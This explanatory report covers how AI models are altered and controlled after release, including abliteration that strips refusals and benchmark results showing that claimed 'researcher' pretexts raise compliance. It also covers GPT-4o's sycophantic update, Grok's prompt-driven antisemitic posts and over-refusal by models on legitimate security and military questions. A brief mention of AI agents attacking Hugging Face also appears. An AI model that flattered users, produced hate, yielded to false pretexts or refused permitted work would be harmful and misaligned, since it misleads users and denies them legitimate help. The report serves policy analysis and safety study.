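Stripped copies of a new model took more than 24 days on average to appear after its release in 2024, but less than three by 2026, according to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, a Spanish-language summary of a report in *WIRED*. Tech Against Terrorism found stripped copies of one Alibaba model within a day of its release. Its researchers ran one on a laptop, and it answered requests about explosives and a biological toxin. A developer who discovers a problem in the week after a release is therefore too late to keep stripped copies from spreading.

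### What the terrorism tests measured

Tech Against Terrorism tested 162 models in 2026 and ranked 134 of them, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. Each model received 627 requests. These were apparently 209 questions asked three ways, since ENTER.CO describes three rounds of just over 200. The user claimed to be a terrorist in one round, presented the request as a covert operation in another, and claimed to be a safety researcher in the last.

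A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 for refusing consistently. The score gave more weight to more serious subjects. Of the 134 models, 81 failed, 51 gave some useful advice but didn't fail outright, and two, both from Anthropic, passed.

This is a strict rule. Suppose 200 of the requests concern mass-casualty subjects and a model gives a complete answer to 0.5% of such requests. Its chance of failing is

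1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

so a model that refuses 99.5% of the time would usually end up in the same category as one that never refuses. The scores out of 100 are therefore more useful for comparing models. On that scale, the difference that abliteration makes is plain from Llama 3.1's fall from 97 to about 3.

News reports disagree slightly about how closed models scored. CBS News reported that they scored about the same as unaltered open-weight models, while ENTER.CO reported that closed models from the big companies did better on average. Both may be right if the difference was small.

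The stated purpose of a request strongly affected whether it got a usable answer. The National reported that self-declared terrorists got one just under 2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for self-declared safety researchers. Anyone can claim to be a researcher, so an attacker willing to lie doesn't always need a stripped model. With a stripped model, though, the attacker doesn't need to lie and gets answers to far more of the questions.

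The organisation had run a smaller pilot in July, and its director describes the results in *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026). The pilot covered 27 models, including two stripped copies that outsiders had made and published. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of answers were full refusals. In another 15%, the model warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway, so a grader who looked only for warnings would have counted these answers as safe.

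The pilot also addressed the objection that people can find such information with a search engine. The team ran equivalent web searches, put together what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded what each model added. According to Hadley, 15 of the 27 models went beyond the search results in at least one answer about explosives or about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

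That is more informative than a count of compliant answers, but a standard that requires only one such answer among many is easy to meet, and the organisation did the searching and grading itself. It also has a stake in the outcome, since it asks governments and developers to fund benchmarks like its own.

### Evidence of use by extremists

The October report found almost no use of these models by terrorists or extremist groups. The exception was a chatbot made by a self-described Nazi, who gave a stripped model a persona and charged $14.88 for access, a reference to neo-Nazi number codes. LBC's headline, which described extremists stripping chatbots "to help plan terror attacks", goes further than the report's finding.

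Tech Against Terrorism keeps a record of real plots and attacks in which AI gave practical help. By July 2026 it contained more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 different tools and linked to over 70 deaths. Some coverage mentions this much larger total alongside stripped models, but it counts cases involving AI of any kind, so it doesn't show that any of the plotters used a stripped model. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* points out that ordinary chatbots with their safeguards in place have also helped people plan mass violence.

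The finding would fit rare use of open-weight models, but it would also fit use that is recent and hard to see, so it does not establish that extremists have no interest in them. Someone who runs a model on a laptop leaves no account or log with a provider, and police might never mention the model even after an arrest. Hadley adds that prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier.

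### Paying for a model without safeguards

People can also pay to use stripped models without their own hardware. Abliteration.ai runs them on its servers and sells access through a website and an API, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Its models include a modified version of GLM-5.3.

Such a service removes one obstacle to misusing the largest models, which is that they are too big to run on a home computer. Hadley calls a model's size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", and the barrier disappears once someone with enough servers offers the model to others.

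The company says it serves defenders. Security teams need to reproduce what an attacker would do, and models with safeguards often refuse to help. A co-founder, who goes by Devon, told reporters the aim was to let defenders move as fast as possible. Some security firms agree that such models are useful for simulated attacks. Others prefer to fine-tune a model for this, which lets them keep its refusals on other subjects.

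In July, when Hugging Face was investigating an attack on its servers, closed models refused to analyse it. This supports the complaint about refusals. It is weaker support for using models with their refusals removed, because the company solved the problem with GLM-5.2 and didn't report having to remove that model's refusals first. Defenders can also apply for looser filters on closed models, although that takes time and not everyone is eligible.

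The military has the same complaint as the security profession. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models on legitimate military questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces, and some models refused as many as 98.2% of them. The researchers then abliterated a version of OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model that had already been trained for military use, which raised the share of questions it answered by 66.5 percentage points. For an army with its own servers, this is an ordinary way to adapt a tool, and the same technique was used to make the copies that worry Tech Against Terrorism.

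A company that hosts a stripped model could check who its customers are and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. Abliteration.ai offers a moderation layer, but customers use it to set their own limits. SC Media reports that the company was working on ways to prevent violence but had not yet introduced robust identity checks. Until it introduces them, attackers can use the service about as easily as defenders can.

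### How Hugging Face moderates stripped models

Most model copies stripped of their safeguards are free, and Hugging Face is the main place to find them. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning and society, told CBS News that it moderates continually and regularly acts against models, datasets and apps that break its content policy. He didn't say how many it had removed. Hugging Face hosts more than 29,000 repositories openly advertised as lacking safeguards, so it evidently doesn't treat removing a model's refusals as a violation in itself.

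Jernite argued that "abliterated" doesn't mean "harmful", because a model's refusals also block legitimate uses. He welcomed the terrorism benchmark as one signal among many, but said some of the report's recommendations were incompatible with open research and could make the wider ecosystem less safe.

The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. CBS News describes Tech Against Terrorism as wanting to ban stripped models from public repositories, but the group makes a narrower request in the passage The National quotes. It asks hosts to keep modified copies that fail an independent test out of search results and recommendations, and to verify the identity of anyone who wants access. A researcher could still get the files under that rule. The main difficulty would be testing tens of thousands of repositories, many of them near-duplicates, and deciding what to do about the untested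 ones.

Rules of this kind don't affect copies that people already have. But moderation can make a stripped model harder to find by accident, which matters more for a curious teenager than for a determined attacker.

### What downloads and page counts leave out

Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. Hugging Face's standard figure covers the previous 30 days. A program that downloads a model each time it starts can add hundreds to that figure, while a company that downloads the model once can serve a million customers. Casper and colleagues reported that the larger gpt-oss model had over 3 million downloads a month. They could tell from this that the release was irreversible, but not how many people were using the model.

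Tse and colleagues note that once a model's weights are public, the original developer can't monitor what people do with them or trace misuse to its source. The developer of a closed model can at least count requests and read some of them.

Better evidence comes from looking for the models where people use them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found uncensored models inside hundreds of malicious applications, including ones that offered malicious code and child sexual abuse material. It also found criminals on underground forums exchanging instructions for building cheap alternatives to commercial crime tools. These findings establish that criminals use such models, but not how many customers the applications had or how well the malicious code worked.

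The harm is clearest for models that make images. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery, which has observed that offenders favour openly available image models because they run offline and without moderation. These images are harmful in themselves, whereas a language model's answer about a weapon or a computer virus causes damage only if somebody acts on it successfully, and that person might have found the information anyway. To estimate the harm from stripped language models, researchers would need to know how often people act on such answers and how often they would have succeeded without them.

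## Closed models after release: what the records show

The developer of a closed model can change it for every user at once. In several cases since 2025, public records show when such a change happened, sometimes to the minute. Observers can treat these cases as natural experiments, comparing the product before and after a change that nobody planned as a test. They are weaker evidence than laboratory experiments because a developer in trouble tends to change several things in the same week.

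| Case | What changed | Who ordered it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 24–29 April 2025 | Weights and system prompt | OpenAI | OpenAI went back to the earlier version |
| Grok, 14 May 2025 | System prompt | An xAI employee, without permission | xAI removed the edit |
| Grok, 7–8 July 2025 | Old instructions returned to the prompt | xAI, apparently by mistake | xAI paused the replies and removed the instructions |
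| Claude Fable 5, 12 June–1 July 2026 | Access, then a filter | The US government and Anthropic | Anthropic restored the model with a stricter filter |
| GPT-4o, August 2025–February 2026 | Availability in ChatGPT | OpenAI | Paying users got the model back for about six months |

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

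OpenAI traces the problem mainly to training. It had used reinforcement learning with a reward that combines several scores, and for this update it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. That score can favor agreeable answers because people sometimes prefer them. OpenAI believes that this score and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

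Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.4 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If the main score counts for 90% of the reward, the frank answer wins, 0.76 to 0.54. If the two scores count equally, the flattering answer wins, 0.70 to 0.60.

The system prompt seems to have contributed to the problem. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the prompt in use at the time told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, while its replacement told it to be direct and avoid flattery. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the first prompt had unintended effects and that the company had found an "antidote".

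OpenAI made the repair in two steps. It changed the prompt late on Sunday, 27 April, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It says the new prompt was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, but it published no measurements from between the two steps, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the prompt removed.

OpenAI replaced the weights anyway, which suggests that the prompt left some of the problem in place, or that the company didn't trust an instruction to work in every conversation. To separate the effects of the prompt and the weights, OpenAI would have had to test the new weights with the old prompt and the old weights with the new one. Only the rollback could remove what the training had added, but it also removed whatever the update had improved.

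OpenAI's checks before the launch had missed the flattery. The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched based on the other results.

Users had little warning either, because OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance. It had already made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT in under a year, all under the name GPT-4o. The name of a closed model therefore doesn't identify a fixed set of weights, so test results from different months may come from different versions of the model.

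### An unauthorised edit to Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide conspiracy*, xAI said somebody had changed the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company called the edit unauthorised and reversed it.

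This is about as clear as a natural experiment with a prompt gets, because the effect appeared on the day of the edit, concerned its subject, and required no training. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out that it is less clear whether the same edit explains Grok's remarks questioning the Holocaust death toll.

The case also shows that a few people can change a closed product. xAI had blamed an unauthorised edit for a similar incident in February. After the second incident, it promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so the public could review every change, IT-Online reported.

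### Whether the prompt explains July

The published prompts soon became evidence in a worse incident, which unfolded as follows:

- **5–6 July 2025:** xAI told Grok to assume that opinions from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. PBS's *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?* describes both instructions.
- **7 July, about 11 p.m. Pacific time:** A software update brought a set of old instructions back into use.
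- **8 July:** Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused its replies and deleted the line about politically incorrect claims, a change that NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) also records.
- **9 July:** xAI replaced the Grok 3 model with Grok 4, as it had planned before the incident.
- **12 July:** xAI added a new line permitting politically incorrect answers.

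xAI blamed the software update, which was live for 16 hours. Its engineers removed or changed parts of the prompt to see which ones caused the offensive replies, according to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). They settled on three lines. One told Grok to speak plainly and not fear offending the politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. When a discussion already contained hate speech, Grok then tended to continue in the same vein.

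Removing prompt lines one at a time is the right kind of test, but only xAI could run it on the actual system. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that the line about offending people never appears in the history of xAI's published prompts, so outsiders who relied on those prompts had an incomplete record.

The "politically incorrect" line, which many people blamed instead, had been in place for a day or two before the worst posts, which came only after the software update. xAI put back a very similar line on 12 July, so the company evidently didn't consider it dangerous by itself, though the line may have made the other instructions more harmful.

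xAI blamed its own update for the July posts. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, say that xAI attributed them to "unauthorized changes", but that was its explanation in May.

Musk offered another explanation, that Grok had been too willing to do what users wanted, which is compatible with an instruction to match the tone of a post. But The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok’s wave of anti-Semitic posts* noted that some of the antisemitic replies appeared without any clear prompting from users.

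The change in Grok's instructions best explains the timing. The researcher Solomon Messing told Engadget that hateful posts on X might have worsened Grok's training data, but *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* adds that gradual changes in the data wouldn't explain such a sudden shift after one update.

The three lines in the prompt probably triggered the posts, but they don't explain the content. None of them mentions Jews or Hitler, and a pharmacy could tell its assistant to sound human and engaging without getting similar posts. The model's weights must already have made it able to write such posts, and its safety training must have been too weak to stop it. The users' posts it was replying to also supplied material.

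The newer model, Grok 4, soon needed patches too. It sometimes gave its surname as Hitler, apparently because it searched the web and found jokes about the earlier incident. Willison (2025) reported that xAI told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity and later added "even when asked" to the instruction. A prompt can fix a fault like this in minutes, but whoever writes it has to anticipate how people will phrase the question.

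### How far the prompts moved Grok's politics

*The New York Times* tested the prompts more systematically. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the method. This test is closer to a controlled experiment than a comparison of old posts, because the questions stay the same while the instructions vary.

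One question was whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok's answer with the May prompt did not choose between them, but its answer with the 6 July prompt was that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, the updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social questions such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025).

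A business version of Grok without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, so much of the slant in the public version came from text that xAI could change in minutes. These figures show the direction of each change but not its size, and they cover only 41 questions. xAI also wrote the prompts in a hurry, so a careful search might find prompts that move the answers further.

Customers of most other services can't check such edits. Neumann and colleagues write that most developers keep their system prompts confidential, although the 109 users they surveyed overwhelmingly wanted transparency. When developers publish the prompts, readers can follow quiet policy changes. For example, Anthropic's instructions for Claude changed within months from allowing some creative writing on sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic content.

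### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A government can also decide who uses a closed model. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for everyone, but kept its other models available.

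The government chose the restriction, and Anthropic extended it to American users because it saw no other way to comply. Bove (2026) gives the same account in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. He adds that, according to *Politico*, the administration had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

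The government feared that hostile users could get past the model's safeguards. Anthropic says the letter gave no details and the reported method essentially involved asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws. The company objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a narrow finding, but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear legal process.

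Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which by Bove's count included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users got the model back on 1 July, after about 18 days without it.

Anthropic describes a new classifier but no change to Fable's weights. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

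The company is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Their draft has four criteria: how much the method adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others can find it. The method that led to the suspension would presumably score low on the first criterion, because Anthropic says weaker models could do the same work.

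Most of the evidence that the flaw was minor comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. Anthropic reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The model returned after a change to one filter, which supports the company's view but would also fit a political settlement. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to avoid a long conflict with the government.

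### When a developer retires a model

Customers can lose access to a model even when it has no safety problem. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained, some because they had built their work around the old model and others because they were attached to its manner. Within days, OpenAI restored it, but only for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

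The reprieve lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but that figure understates demand because people without a subscription couldn't choose it. Users protested again, but OpenAI went ahead. Businesses could still use GPT-4o through the API, but OpenAI is due to remove it there too in January 2027.

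A company can retire a model without deleting it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore bring back a retired Claude model, but customers who depend on one can only ask Anthropic to do so.

### Who can undo a change

Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o rollback with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, whose release the company couldn't reverse. A developer can take an open-weight model off its download page, but this only makes new copies harder to get.

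A developer's control over a closed model matters most when a safeguard fails. If a developer publishes a safer version of an open-weight model, careful users may switch to it, but anyone who wants the unsafe behaviour will keep the old file. A patch to a closed model reaches both groups. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 family, could identify the same software flaws. The government's order led to everyone losing access to Fable 5, but no order could have removed Kimi from the computers of people who had downloaded it.

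Central control can spread mistakes as widely as fixes. OpenAI's April update reached ChatGPT's users within two days, and a single employee's edit changed Grok's replies across X. A pharmacy that runs a downloaded model gets a new version only when it installs one, so it can test the new version first and keep the old one if the old one works better. But it also has to find and fix the model's faults itself.

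Outsiders who dislike a change to a closed model can complain, move to another product, or go to a court or regulator. OpenAI partly gave way to complaints in August 2025. During the July incident, a Turkish court ordered a ban on Grok, and Poland's digital minister said he would report it to the European Commission, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. Such steps may restrict a service or force a correction, but they don't give users a copy of the version they preferred.

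Business customers have somewhat more protection than chat app users. OpenAI's API offers dated versions of many models, so a company can stay on one while ChatGPT changes, until OpenAI retires it. A hosting company can also drop an open-weight model, but another host can offer the same file. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the people who asked in 2026 for its return could still run it, and people who preferred the flattering version could still run that one.

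## Rules and positions on who may modify a model

Almost anyone in the European Union or the United States may retrain or edit a downloaded AI model without asking a regulator. Laws on AI models mostly bind the company that originally trained the model and offer little control over copies that other people already hold. Much of the political debate is therefore about whether developers should publish the weights of their strongest models.

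### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models, such as Kimi or Claude, on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. A provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications).

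The Act doesn't specify when a person who changes someone else's model becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply an answer. A modifier becomes the provider of the new version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a sign of such a difference, the Commission asks whether

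Cₘ > Cₒ / 3

where Cₘ is the number of operations used for the modification and Cₒ is the number used to train the original model.

Many developers don't publish Cₒ. If a modifier can't be expected to know it and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

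The European Commission (2025) chose a relative threshold because the same change takes more computation on a larger model. Training on the same examples takes ten times as many operations if the model has ten times as many weights. A fixed threshold would cover minor changes to huge models but not complete overhauls of small ones.

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, including any new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the duties for that class.

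Someone can also become a model's provider without training anything. This happens if a developer outside the EU clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU, but another company builds the model into a product and sells that product there anyway.

With hosted fine-tuning, it is less clear who modified the model, because the customer chooses the examples and the developer runs the training. The Commission decides case by case and treats control over the weights as a potentially important factor. This factor points to the developer, which keeps the weights.

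### A worked example

The Commission offers a common approximation for the number of operations in training:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. The formula is meant for models that use every weight for every token. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and for those, counting only the active weights gives a better estimate of the computation.

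Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 32 billion active weights on one billion tokens. This takes about

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations

A third of 10²⁵ operations is about 17,000 times the compute used for the fine-tuning. That threshold applies only if the company can't estimate the compute used for the original training, but often it can. For example, Moonshot reported training Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of which is still about 5,200 times the compute used for the fine-tuning.

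If the modifier trains all the weights, P is the same on both sides and cancels out, so the rule depends only on the amount of data. The modifier becomes a provider after training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For Kimi K2, that is over 5 trillion tokens. LoRA skips about a third of the computation, so a modifier who uses it could train on up to about half the original number of tokens before becoming a provider.

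The table applies this to some of the modifications described in earlier sections.

| Modification | Tokens used | Tokens in original training | How far below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above, on Kimi K2 | 1 billion | 15.5 trillion | About 5,200 times |
| Attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* | 305 million | 550 billion | About 600 times |
| Meditron, the medical version of Llama 2 | 48 billion | 2 trillion | About 14 times |
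| Abliteration | None | Any number | No training to count |

Even Meditron, which took far more training than most modifications, would have stayed well below the threshold. The Commission expects few modifiers to cross it at present but thinks the number may grow. Reinforcement learning could reach it sooner than training on ready-made examples. For models with systemic risk, the Commission also counts the operations used to generate training data that isn't public, including answers the modifier discards. If a modifier generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, the operations for all 100 count.

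### What the threshold leaves out

The number of operations measures how much training someone did, but it is a poor indicator of how dangerous the resulting model is. Abliteration, the change that worries regulators most, needs no training and is among the changes that require the least computation.

The Commission could perhaps still treat such a change as significant, because it calls the threshold only an "indicative criterion" in its guidelines. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes the rule more narrowly: modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the computing used for the original model. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. For now, a person who uploads a stripped copy of a model has good reason to think they owe the Commission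 no tests, documents or notice.

If the pharmacy from earlier sections built its assistant on a modified model, it would still have to follow the Act's rules for AI products. Laws against fraud or hacking also apply no matter what software someone uses.

The original developer may also be responsible for small modifications. The Commission justifies its threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risk. By the same reasoning, a provider can foresee that somebody will abliterate its model within days, and should allow for this in its own risk assessment. The guidelines don't state this duty explicitly, but it would fall on a company that has the staff and money to carry it out.

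A lower threshold would have drawbacks too. Most people who fine-tune models are researchers and businesses with harmless aims, and duties designed for Google or OpenAI would stop many of them. A rule that covered only modifications with certain effects, such as removing refusals, would affect fewer people. But it would still cover researchers who remove refusals to study them, and someone would have to test thousands of uploads to enforce it.

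### Recalling a model after others have copied it

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

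On 11 September, a journalist asked Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Regnier publicly mentioned recall as a step for extreme cases and told developers to get their advanced models under control (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The Commission has started with milder steps. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and post-release monitoring of models. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic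 about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

This is consistent with CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, which describes the AI Office as relying mainly on talks with companies. Some campaigners want more than talks. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind an open letter on enforcement, told Soares (2026) that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

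The Act defines recall for AI systems (finished products) as getting them back from users, taking them out of service or disabling them. Withdrawal means stopping further supply. For a closed model, the two have much the same effect, because the developer can switch off access on its own servers. Anthropic switched off access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 under a US order.

The developer of an open-weight model can take down its download page, ask other sites to remove their copies and warn users. These steps may withdraw the model, at least from the main websites, but they can't recall it in the ordinary sense because the developer can't reach the copies people already have.

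The Commission would also have trouble finding anyone else to ask, because Article 93 applies to providers. A website that hosts someone else's model doesn't become its provider, and in most cases a person who uploads a stripped copy doesn't either. The power to recall therefore matters for open weights mainly as a threat before release, when a developer who expects a recall can still decide not to publish.

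### What licences allow

A developer that publishes weights also decides in the licence what people may legally do with them. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify a work and sell the result, so Perplexity didn't need DeepSeek's consent to publish its retrained version. OpenAI used a similarly permissive licence for gpt-oss.

The EU's AI Act exempts a provider from some paperwork if the model's licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it without paying, and its weights and basic documentation are public. A provider outside the EU also doesn't need a representative there. The provider must still meet the Act's copyright requirements and publish a summary of the training data. Neither exemption applies if the model has systemic risk.

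Under the European Commission's rules, a model does not qualify if users need an extra licence for particular commercial uses or above a certain number of users. Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably not qualify, because large companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell it as a service.

The Commission lets a licence forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups. It is less clear whether a licence could forbid removing a model's refusals, because the exception concerns dangerous uses and the Commission otherwise expects everyone to be free to alter the model.

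A ban in a licence would be hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this. Tse and colleagues say that when people modify a model and upload it again, the new page often leaves out the original restrictions.

### Open weights in American law

Federal policy has mostly favoured open weights. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency that advises the president, concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) recounts the agency's recommendation that the government prepare to monitor open weights and act as they became more capable. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and left developers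 to decide whether to publish them.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, American lawmakers proposed that developers build in a way to suspend or shut down their models in an emergency, according to Soares. This could work for a model on the developer's own servers, but someone running a downloaded copy could remove the shutdown mechanism.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must publish a report on each new model when they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. These duties are the same whether the developer sells access to the model or publishes the weights.

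A modifier falls under the California law only if their own training reaches the threshold. The fine-tuning run in the example above would be about 520,000 times too small. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold, and amendments have made it similar to California's law.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have given a developer's duties to any company that fine-tuned one of the largest models using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. It would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies they still controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

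### What auditors of closed models may do

An auditor who can only send prompts to a closed model can't find out how it would behave after retraining. This matters even though the public doesn't have the weights, because somebody might steal them, the developer might sell fine-tuning, and refusals can hide abilities the auditor is trying to measure. Tse and colleagues consider full access to weights and internal signals necessary for audits of open-weight models before release, and the same technical argument applies to closed models.

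Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a rigorous audit requires more than querying a model and reading its outputs. An auditor with full access can search for weaknesses much more efficiently, examine the model's internal signals and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. Developers object that every additional person with access makes theft or a leak more likely. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection, so that they can use the weights without taking a copy.

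Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The wording doesn't settle whether an expert could insist on retraining the model. The Commission also acknowledges that outside evaluation is still a developing profession and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first.

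In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. The evaluators could learn more about modification if they were allowed to train a copy of the model rather than only test the finished one. Working inside the company could let them see test results and safety procedures that outsiders never see, but that alone wouldn't show what the model can do once its refusals are removed.

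Developers have good reason to hesitate before letting outside evaluators train a model, because a retrained copy without refusals is more dangerous than the model they sell, and someone has to guard it and then delete it. The developer could instead do the training to the evaluators' instructions and let them examine the result. OpenAI showed that this kind of training is possible when its staff did it for gpt-oss, but outsiders had to rely on the company's choice of data and settings. Evaluators who can specify both are better able to notice a half-hearted attempt.

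A voluntary pledge also gives no rights to anyone else. A university researcher who wants to study the same model still needs the developer's permission or is limited to the API.

### The argument over prohibiting open weights

In July 2026, more than 70 companies signed a letter against prohibiting open weights. The case for their position is strongest where closed services work badly. A hospital may not be allowed to send patient records to another company's servers, and large developers may not want to improve their models for a language that few customers speak. Tse and colleagues also point to security teams that need to investigate an attack on their own machines, as Hugging Face did, and to the danger of a few companies controlling the strongest AI. Toh and Jain oppose publishing the weights of frontier models but accept most of these benefits.

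Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already questioned part of this case in a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. He argued that open weights don't bring the same benefits as open-source software, because nobody can read a model's weights the way programmers read source code and improve each other's work. He added that somebody still has to pay for the servers to run a large model.

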